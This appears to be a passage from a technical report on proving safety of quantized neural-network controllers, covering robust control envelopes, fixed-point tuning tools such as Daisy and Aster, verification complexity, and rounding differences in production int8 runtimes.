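This division also avoids an obstacle to verifying the integer network directly. A car's motion follows real-valued equations, which lead to real-valued polynomial constraints. Verifiers that describe the integer network as bit-vectors cannot handle these constraints. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, cite this as a limit on using those verifiers to prove safety over unlimited time. Their method starts from the real-valued model.

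### A game between the controller and the errors

The method needs a control envelope, which is a set of rules defining the permitted commands in each situation. It also needs a proof that a vehicle obeying these rules stays safe indefinitely. Engineers write that proof in differential dynamic logic, which can describe both computed decisions and continuous motion. An earlier method, VerSAILLE, then checks that the real-valued network gives only permitted commands, but it does not account for rounding.

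Teuber and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the example of a robot driving toward a wall at distance p. The robot chooses a new velocity v at least every T seconds. The rules permit any forward velocity for which T · v ≤ p, so in exact arithmetic the robot never hits the wall. But when p is 0, the only permitted velocity is 0, and any positive error causes a collision. Stopping earlier does not help, because later errors can still move the robot forward bit by bit. These rules therefore tolerate no deviation, whichever network is used.

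The solution is to let the robot reverse. It can then choose a velocity that satisfies

p − T · (v + δ) ≥ 0,

so at the wall it backs away at a speed of at least δ.

Teuber and colleagues treat the general problem as a game between two players, whose names come from the logic. A good Demon chooses the commands, while a bad Angel chooses the errors and how the environment behaves. The rules are robust if Demon can always keep the vehicle safe, and a sufficient condition for this is:

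for every state and every sensing error, there is a permitted command that remains permitted after every output error up to δ.

A network does not get to search for a good command, because it always outputs the one it computes. It therefore has to pass a stricter check:

for every state x, sensing error s and output error e, the command f(x + s) + e is permitted in state x.

Both conditions are formulas of real arithmetic, which a computer can decide in principle. Checking the rules before the network saves effort, since no network can pass if the rules tolerate no error. Without this check, engineers would not know whether a proof failed because of the network or the rules. But the check is incomplete, so it can fail even when the rules do tolerate some error.

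The output error e includes both rounding error and actuator error, such as when brakes respond a little too weakly, so the two together must stay within the permitted deviation δ. If the actuator can be off by 0.2, a δ of 0.25 leaves only 0.05 for rounding.

In the robot example, the researchers place the robot between two walls 100 units apart, with one decision per second. A simple formula stands in for the network:

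f(p) = 9.5 − 100/(p + 10).

The robot is provably safe with sensing errors and output errors of up to 0.25 each. The tightest case occurs when the robot is at the wall but the sensor reads 0.25. The formula then gives a velocity of 9.5 − 100/10.25 = −0.256, and the worst output error raises this to −0.006, so the robot still backs away. An earlier version of the formula had 10 in place of 9.5, which gave a velocity of exactly 0 at the wall and left no tolerance for error. Lowering the constant to 9.5 made the controller slightly more cautious, which allowed the tolerance of 0.25.

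### From the tolerance to running code

Once δ is known, the tool Daisy chooses the number formats. It uses fixed-point numbers, which are integers with an implied binary point. If a format keeps n bits after the point and the hardware cuts off the rest, each rounding loses at most 2⁻ⁿ. Daisy widens all the numbers together until it can prove that the total error is within δ. It then tries to narrow individual variables, recalculating the error bound each time.

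For the robot, a version that uses 32 bits for every number has a proved error of at most 0.00000537 and takes 68 clock cycles on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure. The safety proof still holds with an error about 46,000 times as large. Given that larger limit, Daisy produced a version that uses at most 17 bits per number and takes 30 cycles.

The automotive case is adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car behind the vehicle in front without hitting it or falling too far back. The network has 256 ReLU neurons and more than 12,000 parameters, and it sets the relative acceleration from the relative position and speed. Earlier work had proved the network safe in exact arithmetic, but Teuber and colleagues found that the rules behind this proof were not robust. The rules permit an acceleration as long as full braking could still prevent a crash. This assumes that the car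 brakes at exactly full force, so the guarantee no longer holds if an error makes braking even slightly weaker. The researchers revised the rules, proved the new ones safe and verified the network against them.

They also trained a version that chooses among full braking, no acceleration and full acceleration. No positive δ can keep all of a classifier's decisions the same (see the previous section), so the proof has to show that decisions change only where the resulting command is still safe.

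| | Computes an acceleration | Chooses one of three actions |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted deviation δ | 1.0 | 0.01 |
| Verification in exact arithmetic | 2.02 minutes | 59 seconds |
| Verification with deviation δ | 9.3 minutes | 1 minute |
| Time to generate the code | 1.53 hours | 2.01 hours |
| Width of the numbers | 31 to 32 bits | 29 to 32 bits |
| Clock cycles per decision | 567 | 579 |

These proofs cover every step from the car's motion to the fixed-point code, and their safety guarantee has no time limit. But mixed precision saved little over uniform 32-bit code. It used 3.66% fewer bits for the first network and 2.14% fewer for the second, and the running time hardly changed. Two networks for aircraft collision avoidance needed 42 bits in uniform precision.

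A δ of 1.0 seems large, so the need for about 32 bits probably reflects Daisy's conservative error bounds more than the network's actual sensitivity to rounding. An 8-bit version might also be safe, but Daisy cannot prove it. Until a tool can, the tolerance of 1.0 does not help anyone deploy the network in int8.

### Choosing every width in one optimization

Daisy slows down on larger networks because it repeats its error analysis for each combination of widths. *Sound Mixed Fixed-Point Quantization of Neural Networks* (Lohar, Jeangoudoux and colleagues, 2023) replaces this search with a single MILP. The paper's tool, Aster, first uses interval analysis to find how large each value can become and therefore how many bits it needs before the binary point. The MILP then chooses the number of bits after the point to minimize the total width while keeping the error within δ. Finally, Aster gives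 the weights and intermediate products enough bits for each weighted sum to be accurate to the chosen width.

Their small example has two layers and δ = 0.1. Each layer rounds once after the weighted sum and once after adding the bias. If these steps keep a and b fractional bits in the first layer and c and d in the second, the condition is

0.35 · (2⁻ᵃ + 2⁻ᵇ) + 2⁻ᶜ + 2⁻ᵈ ≤ 0.1.

The factor 0.35 limits how much of the first layer's error reaches the output. Four fractional bits everywhere would give an error of 0.169, which is too much, while five everywhere would give 0.084. Another solution keeps both weighted sums at four bits and gives the bias additions five and eight bits, for an error of 0.099. By Aster's measure, this uses 16% fewer resources than five bits everywhere, because the multiplications account for most of the total. The powers of two are not linear, so Aster lists their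 possible values and has the solver pick one from each list.

Lohar and colleagues tested Aster on 18 controllers with 60 to 44,545 parameters. The table shows some of the results for δ = 0.001, with Daisy's mixed-precision mode for comparison.

| Controller | Parameters | Aster: tuning time | Aster: clock cycles | Daisy: tuning time | Daisy: clock cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 60 | 1.7 seconds | 12 | 4.2 seconds | 12 |
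| Cruise control, 3 hidden layers | 980 | 7.3 seconds | 44 | 4.9 minutes | 49 |
| Cruise control, 5 hidden layers | 1,820 | 13 seconds | 72 | no solution | – |
| Simple car model | 3,500 | 50 seconds | 27 | 2.8 hours | 178 |
| Drone, medium network | 12,033 | 12 minutes | 8,310 | over 5 hours | – |
| Drone, large network | 44,545 | 3.8 hours | did not compile | over 5 hours | – |

Aster found suitable widths for 15 of the 18 controllers and Daisy for 9. With the stricter limit of 0.00001, Aster still succeeded on 14. For the car model, it chose widths between 18 and 34 bits. The MILP took at most 0.15 seconds when it had a solution, so most of the tuning time went into the other steps.

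Depth was a bigger obstacle than size. Aster failed on the cruise-control networks with 7 and 10 hidden layers, although the larger of them has only 3,920 parameters. The interval analysis overestimates the values a little more at every layer, and in the networks where Aster failed, the computed ranges reached about a billion, which is too wide to give a useful error bound. The third failure was on an aircraft network, but Aster found a solution in 16 seconds when the researchers narrowed one input from between −133 and −129 to between −130 and −129.

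Lohar and colleagues chose the limits of 0.001 and 0.00001 because the benchmark networks had no stated tolerance and these values seemed reasonable for embedded controllers. The limits were not derived from safety proofs. Aster therefore proves that ε ≤ δ, and a closed-loop analysis has to supply δ. Teuber and colleagues considered Aster for this purpose but chose Daisy, because Aster is limited to 32-bit precision and its range estimates become too loose for deeper networks.

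### A tolerance built into the network

For some networks, engineers can calculate a tolerance directly from the weights. Li, Leong and Chaffey (2026), in *Quantization Robustness of Monotone Operator Equilibrium Networks*, study networks that repeat one layer until its output stops changing. A number m, which depends only on the weight matrix W, guarantees that this process settles on a single answer as long as m is positive. If quantization changes the matrix by ΔW, the guarantee survives whenever ‖ΔW‖ < m, where ‖ΔW‖ is the most that ΔW can stretch any vector of length 1. The settled state then moves by at most

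‖ΔW‖ / (m − ‖ΔW‖),

relative to its original size.

In an MNIST classifier, m was 0.227 and 8-bit weights gave ‖ΔW‖ = 0.035, so the state could change by at most 18%, and the actual change was much smaller. The iteration still converged when Li and colleagues quantized the trained network to 5 or more bits, but not at 3 or 4 bits. The check takes one short calculation, but it applies only to networks with this structure and does not establish that a vehicle is safe. Researchers have used related networks as controllers with stability guarantees.

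### Correcting classifications while the network runs

For decisions that change under small errors, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2025), in *Quantization with Guaranteed Floating-Point Neural Network Classifications*, instead use a tool called CoMPAQt. It detects possible disagreements at run time and falls back on a more precise network.

Before deployment, CoMPAQt computes, for each class, the largest lead with which the quantized network can choose that class while the original network chooses another. If the quantized network chooses the class with a larger lead, the original network must choose it too. The 2ε rule in the previous section provides the same kind of guarantee, but it adds up the worst errors of separate scores, while CoMPAQt maximizes the lead directly over all possible inputs.

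At run time, the system starts with the 8-bit network and moves to 12 bits, 16 bits or floating point only when necessary. Suppose the limits for the predicted class are 10 at 8 bits, 5 at 12 bits and 1 at 16 bits. If the 8-bit network's lead is 2, the system skips the 12-bit network, which would probably not reach its limit of 5, and runs the 16-bit one. If the 16-bit network's lead exceeds 1, the system returns its answer. Otherwise it runs the original floating-point network.

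CoMPAQt computes the limits with a MILP that contains both networks. It encloses each neuron's rounding steps in a parallelogram rather than describing them exactly, which reduces the binary variables for an 8-bit neuron from ten to at most two. It also adds constraints that link each quantized neuron to its original. The solver stops after 1.5 hours. If the search is unfinished, the limit is higher than necessary but still valid, so it causes extra corrections without invalidating the guarantee.

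Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen estimate that the correction reduces the computation needed for multiplication by an average factor of 3.8 compared with the floating-point network. They calculated this figure, rather than measuring speed, by taking the computation per multiplication to be the square of the number of bits and counting 32-bit floating point as 24 bits. Systems that started at 8 bits needed about twice as much computation as a plain 8-bit network. The plain networks already agreed with the original on 96.8% to 99.8% of the test inputs, so the extra computation serves to correct the remaining few percent and provide the guarantee.

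How often the system needs a second run depends on the task. On a network that predicts credit defaults, 81% of the test inputs had a lead above the 8-bit limit, compared with only 14% on an MNIST network. All the networks were small, with two hidden layers of 50 neurons or two small convolutional layers.

If the correction works as described, it suits the error-bound route well, because every property proved about the original network's decisions carries over with no loss of margin. In the worst case, however, an input passes through all four networks, which by the same estimate takes 1.8 times as much multiplication as the floating-point network alone. Because a car has to decide within a fixed time, its designers would have to plan for this worst case and could not use a slower chip, although they would still save energy.

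A second version of the correction avoids high precision by using several quantized networks with different training histories. It returns an answer as soon as one of them exceeds its limit, and warns the user if none does. But the guarantee applies to the floating-point original of whichever network produced the answer, so a safety proof would have to cover the originals of all the networks.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen also ran 10,000 simulations of aircraft avoiding each other, each lasting 300 seconds. With the correction, the aircraft always followed the same path as with the floating-point networks. With plain 8-bit networks, the paths differed by 72,104 feet on average, and with 4-bit networks by 1,295,527 feet. The 4-bit figure would require the paths to separate at almost four times the speed of sound, so it probably adds up distances over time. The comparison still shows that a few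 changed decisions can lead to a very different path, though not necessarily an unsafe one. In the one simulation described in detail, the aircraft with 8-bit networks took another route but kept a safe distance.

### Int8 hardware and input ranges

None of these tools yet produces a guaranteed network for a typical int8 accelerator. Daisy and Aster generate code for FPGAs, where every operation can have its own width. The two cruise-control networks that Daisy converted needed 29 to 32 bits, and the aircraft networks needed more. An accelerator that multiplies only 8-bit numbers cannot run this code. CoMPAQt analyses 8-bit weights and activations but keeps the biases and sums in floating point. Its 8-bit network therefore differs from the integer network g, and its 12-bit network has no counterpart on most chips.

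For small controllers, it may be simplest not to use int8. A network with 12,000 parameters needs about 12,000 multiplications per decision, which an ordinary processor can handle in 32-bit integers. Int8 matters most for camera networks, but these are far larger than any network these tools have handled, and nobody has used a closed-loop proof to derive a permitted deviation for them.

The guarantees also depend on the stated input ranges. Aster and Daisy reserve just enough bits for the largest value the ranges allow. If a sensor reports a larger value, a number can overflow, making the error large. CoMPAQt assumes that every input lies between 0 and 1.

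A closed-loop proof can justify part of this assumption. In the robot example, it guarantees that the robot stays between the walls, so its true position is between 0 and 100. But with a sensor error of up to 0.25, the reading can be anywhere from −0.25 to 100.25, and the number formats have to cover this range. The proof cannot rule out a broken sensor. Engineers can check the range of each input before it reaches the network, but the vehicle then needs a safe reaction when the check fails.

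A manufacturer that can replace its controller may not need a rounding budget. The logic-circuit controllers in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* divide the possible states into a finite number of boxes and assign one exact command to each. The verifier follows these boxes through the equations of motion. If the set of reachable states stops growing without touching an unsafe state, the controller is safe indefinitely. The paper uses this analysis to repair unsafe controllers for three simulated tasks, including adaptive cruise control. The computed command is the same in the proof and in the circuit, though sensor and actuator errors would still need a tolerance.

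## Whether exact verification is inherently harder

Verifiers for integer networks have handled much smaller networks than verifiers for real-valued ones. Possible reasons are that fewer people have worked on them and that the problem itself is harder. A theorem published by Henzinger and colleagues in 2020 suggests that it is harder, but *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Eric Alsmann, Martin Lange and Marco Sälzer, May 2026) shows that this theorem does not apply once the network's number format is fixed, as it is in int8.

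### NP and PSPACE

Complexity theory classifies problems by how quickly the work needed to solve them grows with the length of their description. Growth is considered manageable if it is polynomial, meaning no faster than some fixed power of that length.

NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. In verification, the question is whether a counterexample exists. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and no known algorithm solves them in polynomial time in every case.

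PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP, and most computer scientists believe it also includes harder problems. A PSPACE-hard problem is at least as hard as everything in PSPACE.

Verifying a real-valued ReLU network against linear constraints is NP-complete. The certificate for a counterexample is a list of which ReLUs are active. Once that list is fixed, the network is linear, and linear programming can find a matching counterexample in polynomial time.

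To show that the problem is also as hard as any in NP, one can build logic gates from ReLUs. If a and b are each 0 or 1, then

- "not a" is relu(1 − a)
- "a or b" is relu(a + b) − relu(a + b − 1)
- "a and b" is relu(a + b − 1).

A network made of these gates outputs 1 exactly when its inputs satisfy a given logical formula. Proving that the output never reaches 1 means proving the formula has no solution, which is famously hard. Another gate detects inputs strictly between 0 and 1, so the property can exclude them.

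VNN-COMP, the annual verification competition, uses 100 networks of this kind to catch wrong answers. According to Ladner and colleagues, half of the formulas have a solution and half do not, so the correct verdicts are known in advance.

The gates use only the numbers 0, 1/2 and 1, which even a coarse fixed-point format can represent, so verifying a quantized network is also NP-hard. The dispute is about whether it is even harder.

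### How the PSPACE proof works

Henzinger and colleagues start from logical formulas that contain "for every" and "there is". A simple example is:

for every a there is a b such that exactly one of them is 1.

This is true because b can always be the opposite of a. One proves it by listing the right b for each a. With k "for every" variables, the list can have 2ᵏ entries, which is too long for a short certificate.

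The proof packs the entire list into a single number, with one bit for each case. The example has two cases, so its numbers have two bits. The network outputs 01 for a, because a is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. It takes b as an input, which the solver may choose freely. If the solver chooses 10, then b is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. The specification applies the formula to all bits at once:

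(a or b) and not (a and b) = 11 and not 00 = 11.

Both bits are 1, so the formula holds in both cases.

The order of the variables matters. "There is a b such that for every a exactly one of them is 1" is false, because the same b has to work for both values of a. The network enforces this by copying a single bit of b into both positions, which leaves only 00 and 11. The specification then gives 01 or 10, and neither is all ones. For longer numbers, the network repeats a block of bits by shifting it and adding it to itself, which doubles the number of copies each time and needs only a few layers.

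Three "for every" variables have eight cases, which fit exactly in an 8-bit number, one bit per case. Forty variables would need numbers with 2⁴⁰ bits, each filling 137 gigabytes. But the width 2⁴⁰ takes only 41 digits to write in binary, so the description of the verification problem stays short while the numbers inside it become exponentially long. This problem is so hard because complexity theory measures the work against the length of the description.

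Henzinger and colleagues note that their specification language is more powerful than most applications require. It can combine whole bit strings, whereas a typical safety property, such as an output limit, is a combination of linear inequalities. They still took the theorem as a sign that inefficient tools were not the only reason integer verifiers were slow.

### Why the theorem does not cover int8

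The PSPACE proof depends on the bit width being stated separately from the weights. Alsmann and colleagues show how the problem changes when the weights are already stored in the number format. If each weight has 2⁴⁰ bits, the network's description is at least that long, so its numbers are no longer exponentially longer than the description of the problem.

This puts the problem back in NP, with the counterexample as the certificate. A computer checks that the input is in the permitted set, runs the network once and checks whether the output violates the property. For an int8 network that reads MNIST images, the certificate is 784 bytes long. The argument holds whenever the input is short and the network runs quickly, so it also covers networks with zero-points, 32-bit accumulators and the rescaling factor M.

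The table gives their results in simplified form. "Linear" and "bit-vector" describe how the property is written.

| Network and number format | Linear | Bit-vector |
|---|---|---|
| Real-valued model | NP-complete | – |
| Weights already stored in the format | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Exact weights, fixed-point width given separately | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Exact weights, floating-point width given separately, exponent size fixed | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
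| Exact weights, any floating-point width given separately | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard; exact class unknown |

A finished int8 network belongs in the second row. The lower rows cover cases where someone receives a trained network and an instruction to run it at a certain number of bits.

Even then, linear properties stay in NP. If linear constraints have a solution, they have one with a moderate number of digits, so a certificate does not need exponentially long numbers. Bit-vector properties can require such numbers, as the truth tables above do.

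Henzinger and colleagues attribute the extra difficulty to the quantized network, because bit-vector formulas alone are only NP-complete, while Alsmann and colleagues attribute it to the specification language. The table shows that the difficulty requires both bit-vector properties and a separate width. The problem stays in NP if the weights are already stored in the format or if the properties are linear.

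Alsmann and colleagues also proved that the fixed-point problem is in PSPACE. Their method reads the numbers one bit at a time, starting with the lowest, and stores only the carries and some information about rounding. Floating-point numbers must first be shifted so that their digits line up, and if the exponent can be arbitrarily large, the method may have to store exponentially many bits.

### Why staircases are still slower in practice

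Alsmann and colleagues conclude that sound verification of quantized networks is possible with no asymptotic overhead over real-valued solvers. This is encouraging, but two problems in the same complexity class can take very different amounts of time to solve, and even a polynomial translation from one to the other can make a problem hundreds of times larger.

The example network shows how. On the nine inputs around (9, 6), the first hidden sum s lies between 33 and 45. If ties round up, its rounded value h jumps from 2 to 3 between s = 39 and s = 40. The sum is always a whole number, so two ReLUs reproduce the jump exactly:

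h = 2 + relu(s − 39) − relu(s − 40).

A real-valued verifier could therefore analyse an integer network without special support for rounding. If it proved the property for all real inputs in the box, the proof would also cover the integer inputs.

An 8-bit neuron can have 255 jumps, which would take 510 ReLUs to represent. A network with 512 hidden neurons could therefore need 261,120 ReLUs. Small input sets need far fewer, because only the jumps within each neuron's range matter. This helps explain why direct verification works best when the permitted change to the input is small.

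Extra bends can make verification harder even if the function stays the same. One VNN-COMP benchmark, ReluSplitter, rewrites a network into an equivalent one in which more ReLUs can switch between active and inactive, to make the same property harder to prove. The benchmark's designers gave the rewritten versions three times as much time.

Rounding also weakens the straight-line approximations that make real-valued verifiers fast. In a real-valued network, a ReLU whose input is always positive is exactly linear, so it adds no error to the approximation. On the nine inputs, the first hidden neuron's input is always positive and the second neuron's output is always 0, so a linear analysis finds the exact minimum of f, 0.164.

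In the integer network, even the first neuron is a staircase. The simplest linear approximation puts it between two parallel lines:

s/16 − 0.5 ≤ h ≤ s/16 + 0.5.

At s = 33, the lower line gives h ≥ 1.5625 and an output of at least 0.098. This is too low to prove the limit of 0.12, although the integer network never outputs less than 0.125. If the solver also requires h to be a whole number, it can raise the bound on h to 2, which proves the limit.

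In this small case, rounding the ends of the interval would have been enough. In deeper networks, the half steps can add up. Suppose that each neuron has 100 inputs, that the weights have an average size of 0.1 and that all layers use the same scale. An uncertainty of half a step in every input can then shift the next sum by

100 · 0.1 · 0.5 = 5 steps.

Rounding adds another half step. The uncertainty can reach 55 steps after the next layer and 555 after the one following, which is more than the 256 levels of an 8-bit neuron. Better methods track errors that cancel, but they must also allow for a new rounding error in every neuron that can take more than one value.

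Solvers can recover the lost precision with integer variables, but the search takes longer. In a network with 512 hidden neurons, of which 50 can be either active or inactive, an exact encoding of the real-valued model needs 50 binary variables, since the other neurons are linear. An exact encoding of the integer network needs an integer variable for every neuron that can take more than one value, which may be most of the 512, and more binary variables for the clamps.

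Each additional bit doubles the number of quantization levels. Henzinger and colleagues say this is why techniques based on linear programming, which work well for ordinary ReLU networks, become extremely inefficient for quantized ones.

### The sizes that verifiers reach

The table compares networks from the two studies of exact integer verification described earlier with some benchmarks from VNN-COMP 2026. The competition figures are the sizes of the networks the tools attempted to verify, and the tools did not settle every property.

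| Network | Analysis | Parameters | Input values |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST classifier, 6 bits | Exact integer | 52,650 | 784 |
| MNIST classifier, 8 bits | Exact integer | about 670,000 | 784 |
| Vision transformers | VNN-COMP | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | VNN-COMP | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | VNN-COMP | 3.6 million | 9,408 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | VNN-COMP | 138 million | 150,528 |

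Parameter count alone is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG-16 had only 18 properties, with an average of 20 minutes for each. Another benchmark has networks with up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs. Part of each network generates a camera image of a vehicle at a chosen distance ahead, and the rest estimates the distance from the image. The property to prove is that the estimate is close to the chosen distance. Five inputs are much easier to cover than thousands of pixels, but the proof applies only to images the generator can produce.

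The traffic-sign classifiers are themselves heavily quantized. Most of their weights are +1 or −1, and their activation is a sign function, a staircase with a single step. Real-valued verifiers can thus already accept some staircases. Such coarse weights can reduce accuracy. The only one of the three networks with no real-valued parameters recognized 81.5% of the German signs, while the other two recognized 95.3% and 96.5%. Its smaller input images may explain part of the difference.

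Real-valued verification can also run out of time. Ladner and colleagues describe a test of six image classifiers trained to be easy to verify. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 properties and timed out on 2,994 of them (5%). It timed out most often, on 14.3% of properties, for a wide network that classifies 32-by-32-pixel photographs, where each color value could change by 2/255. The rate for a narrower version was 6.6%. For networks of the same design trained for changes of 8/255, the verifier timed out on only 1.3% of properties, but those networks classified just 57% to 58% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 84% to 85% for the networks trained for 2/255.

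Manufacturers rarely publish the size of the perception networks in their cars, but public object detectors give an idea of the scale. YOLOv2, an older detector, has roughly 50 million parameters and usually takes images of 416 by 416 pixels. VNN-COMP includes a version of it, but the benchmark's designers replaced the main part with a much smaller network and reduced the images to 52 by 52, or 1/64 as many pixels. The property to be verified is also modest, since it only requires that at least one predicted box still identify the same object.

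A color camera with 1,920 by 1,080 pixels produces 6.2 million values per frame. Designers usually shrink the image before it reaches the network, but even at a quarter of the width and height it has 388,800 values, more than twice as many as VGG-16 receives. Many recent driving networks also contain transformers. The two transformers in the competition have only two or three layers, and their designers simplified them further to make verification feasible.

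No verifier, real-valued or integer, has proved useful properties of a full-size camera network over a large set of inputs. For small controllers, with a few inputs and thousands of parameters, exact integer verification is often feasible.

### What an exact error bound costs

The error-bound route avoids most of the difficulty with staircase functions if ε may exceed the true maximum deviation, but finding the exact maximum brings the difficulty back.

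When the approximate stage of QEBVerif, the tool by Zhang and colleagues, leaves a question open, the exact stage gives a MILP solver four groups of constraints. They describe the real-valued model, the integer network, the permitted inputs, and the condition that the deviation is at least ε. The last group needs an absolute value, which is not linear. For a deviation d, the tool uses the identity

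|d| = 2 · max(d, 0) − d

and represents the maximum with one additional switch. At (9, 6), for example, d is −0.067, so the maximum is 0 and the result is 0.067.

The exact stage thus has to encode both the full integer network, as a direct proof would, and the full real-valued model. If the integer network needs 400 whole-number variables and the real-valued model needs 50 switches, the solver must handle all 450 together. The problem is still in NP, because an integer input is a short certificate that can be checked by running both networks on it. But it is a larger problem than direct verification, and the resulting proof can still lose margin.

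At 8 bits, the approximate stage took 1.4 seconds per task for the smallest MNIST network and 21 seconds for the one with 669,700 parameters. Zhang and colleagues limited the exact stage to an hour per task and, to save time and computing resources, did not run it on their largest network. The largest networks with exact error bounds are therefore about the same size as the largest verified directly.

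The approximate stage scales further, but it takes longer when the engineer needs tighter bounds. For the largest network at 8 bits, the simple interval version took 126 seconds and produced deviation ranges that averaged 226 wide. The symbolic version took 274 seconds and reduced the average width to 6.2.

Engineers can also tighten an approximate bound by splitting the input set into smaller boxes, which works well for networks with few inputs. In the ACAS Xu tests, each of the five inputs could vary by up to 26 steps in either direction, giving 53 values. A box of radius 3 covers seven values per input, so eight boxes cover one input and 8⁵ = 32,768 cover all five. At 1.1 seconds per box, the analysis would take about ten hours, or less if the boxes ran in parallel. If the other boxes behave like those that Zhang and colleagues tested at 8 bits, most of the resulting ranges would be narrow,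 whereas a single analysis of the whole set gave ranges about 210 wide on average.

The same division is impossible for images, because 784 pixels would produce 8⁷⁸⁴ boxes, a number with 709 digits. For a camera network, engineers have to bound the deviation over the whole input set at once, or over a few large parts of it, and accept the margin lost to this approximation.

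## What each proof takes for granted

Both routes prove a statement about the integer network g. If the verifier's description of g differs from the program on the chip in even one rounding step, a correct proof about that description may not hold for the car. The error-bound route also makes assumptions about how the real-valued model f relates to g, and both routes assume that the verifier's own arithmetic is correct.

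### What the encodings leave out

Most published encodings cover a simpler layer than those in production software, because they assume power-of-two scales and no zero-points. Debbas and colleagues include a zero-point in their general definition of quantization, but they too analyse a network without one.

Arm's neural network library for its small Cortex-M processors once used this simple arithmetic. *CMSIS-NN* (2018) describes how the library rescaled with a bit shift, because some of those processors may lack floating-point hardware. According to Arm's *CMSIS NN* (2024), the library now follows the scheme of TensorFlow Lite, which Google now calls LiteRT.

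LiteRT adds zero-points and per-channel weight scales, so each channel can have its own rescaling factor M. It also rounds the last layer's result to 8 bits, while Debbas and colleagues leave the final sum unrounded, as in the example network. This rounding can increase the deviation by up to half an output step, which is 0.008 for the output scale of 0.016 in the int8 layer at the start of this report.

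Replacing M with a nearby power of two would change the layer's output. In that int8 layer, M was 0.0125, which turned the sum 5,250 into 66. The nearest powers of two, 1/64 and 1/128, would give 82 and 41. An engineer could make M exactly 1/64 by changing the output scale to 0.0128, but the upper clamp would then cut off everything above 3.26 instead of 4.08. Engineers who want to use a power-of-two verifier therefore have to convert the network with power-of-two multipliers from the start.

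The EQV tool described earlier comes closer to production arithmetic, and for some runtimes a verifier has less to model. TensorRT, NVIDIA's software for running networks on its own chips, uses a scale without an offset (zero-point), according to NVIDIA's *Working with Quantized Types*. A verifier for TensorRT can therefore leave out zero-points.

Google specifies the data type, range and scale of every LiteRT operator, but not the rounding rule. Instead, Google provides tests with a tolerance for each operation, and says it cannot give hard guarantees. A tolerance is enough for checking accuracy, but an exact proof requires the specific integer each operation outputs.

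### One bound under three rounding rules

The example network shows how much the rounding rule matters. Microchip's *Rounding*, part of the manual for one of the chip maker's compilers, lists three rules that a programmer can choose for the whole program or for a single function: round down, round to the nearest integer with ties going up, or round to the nearest integer with ties going to the even neighbor.

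On the nine inputs around (9, 6), only the first hidden neuron contributes to the output under all three rounding rules. At (9, 5), its value before rounding is 2.5, which becomes 3 if ties round up and 2 if ties round to the even neighbor. Rounding down turns every sum from 33 to 45 into 2, so the output is 0.125 for all nine inputs.

| Rounding rule | Output at (9, 5) | Output at (10, 5) | Largest deviation from f | Minimum that f and ε guarantee |
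|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest, ties up | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.067, at (9, 6) | 0.097 |
| Nearest, ties to even | 0.125 | 0.1875 | 0.071, at (9, 5) | 0.093 |
| Down | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.095, at (10, 5) | 0.069 |

The bound ε = 0.067 is therefore correct for a chip that rounds ties up and false for the other two. The earlier proof that the output is at least 0.09 holds under both versions of rounding to the nearest integer. It fails if the chip rounds down, because the lower bound from f and ε is then only 0.069. The property is still true, since the output never falls below 0.125.

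Direct proofs have the same weakness. For example, a property might require the output to be at least 0.15 whenever the first input is 10. Rounding to the nearest integer makes all three outputs 0.1875, so the property holds, but rounding down makes them all 0.125, so it fails.

Approximate methods can also depend on the tie-rounding rule, even though they overestimate. The formulas of Debbas and colleagues round ties to the even neighbor. If the first input is 8 or 9 and the second is 5, 6 or 7, the first hidden sum lies between 33 and 40, which rescales to between 2.06 and 2.5. Both ends round to 2, so the method treats the neuron as a constant and gives an output of exactly 0.125. But a chip that rounds ties up outputs 0.1875 at (9, 5).

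Ties are common when the scale is a power of two. The example network's shift drops four bits, so one sum in 16 lies exactly halfway between two integers. Developers of a project hosted by the Eclipse Foundation found a mismatch on ties when they compared simulated quantization with the real integer version. The simulation rounded ties to the nearest even integer, while the bit shift rounded them up.

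### How production code rounds

A production runtime multiplies by a stored whole number and then shifts the result. Programmers have written this step in at least two ways, and Google's matrix multiplication library, ruy, illustrates both.

One version of Google's (2020) rescaling code computes the full product and rounds once, with ties going up. Another version, which Google copied from TensorFlow Lite, multiplies by the stored number and rounds to an integer, then shifts that integer and rounds again.

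The int8 layer from the start of this report shows when the two disagree. The converter represents 0.8 by a whole number slightly less than 0.8 · 2³¹. For the inputs 1.02 and −0.44, the sum is 5,240, and 5,240 · 0.0125 is exactly 65.5.

- Rounding once: the stored number is slightly too small, so the product is just under 65.5 and becomes 65.
- Rounding twice: 5,240 times the stored factor is just under 4,192 and becomes 4,192. Dividing by 64 gives exactly 65.5, which becomes 66.

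With this factor, the two versions disagree on one sum in 80. A verifier that uses the exact factor 0.0125 and rounds ties up gets 66, which matches the code that rounds twice but not the code that rounds once, even though both versions also round ties up.

A single runtime can use both single and double rounding. In *Mixed rounding behavior in quantized model using TFL Interpreter*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user built a tiny int8 model for each of seven operators, searched for inputs on which the two methods disagree, and ran them on the reference code of TensorFlow 2.21.0. The post lists single rounding for fully connected layers, ordinary convolutions and averages, and double rounding for addition, subtraction, multiplication and depthwise convolutions, which process each channel separately. It gives only one input per operator, but that is enough to rule out one of the two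 methods for that operator. Many compact image networks combine ordinary and depthwise convolutions, so an exact model of one may need both methods. Arm's library offers only one switch for all operators.

Reimplementing TensorFlow Lite's arithmetic correctly is difficult. In *Issue Replicating TF-Lite Conv2D Quantized Inference Output*, another forum post, a user rewrote the convolution step with both rounding versions and compared the results with TensorFlow Lite's on three sums. TensorFlow Lite's result matched both versions on one sum and only double rounding on another. On the third, both versions gave −31 and TensorFlow Lite gave −30. The cause may be a mistake in the user's code, but a verifier's developers could make the same mistake and would not notice it without a similar comparison.

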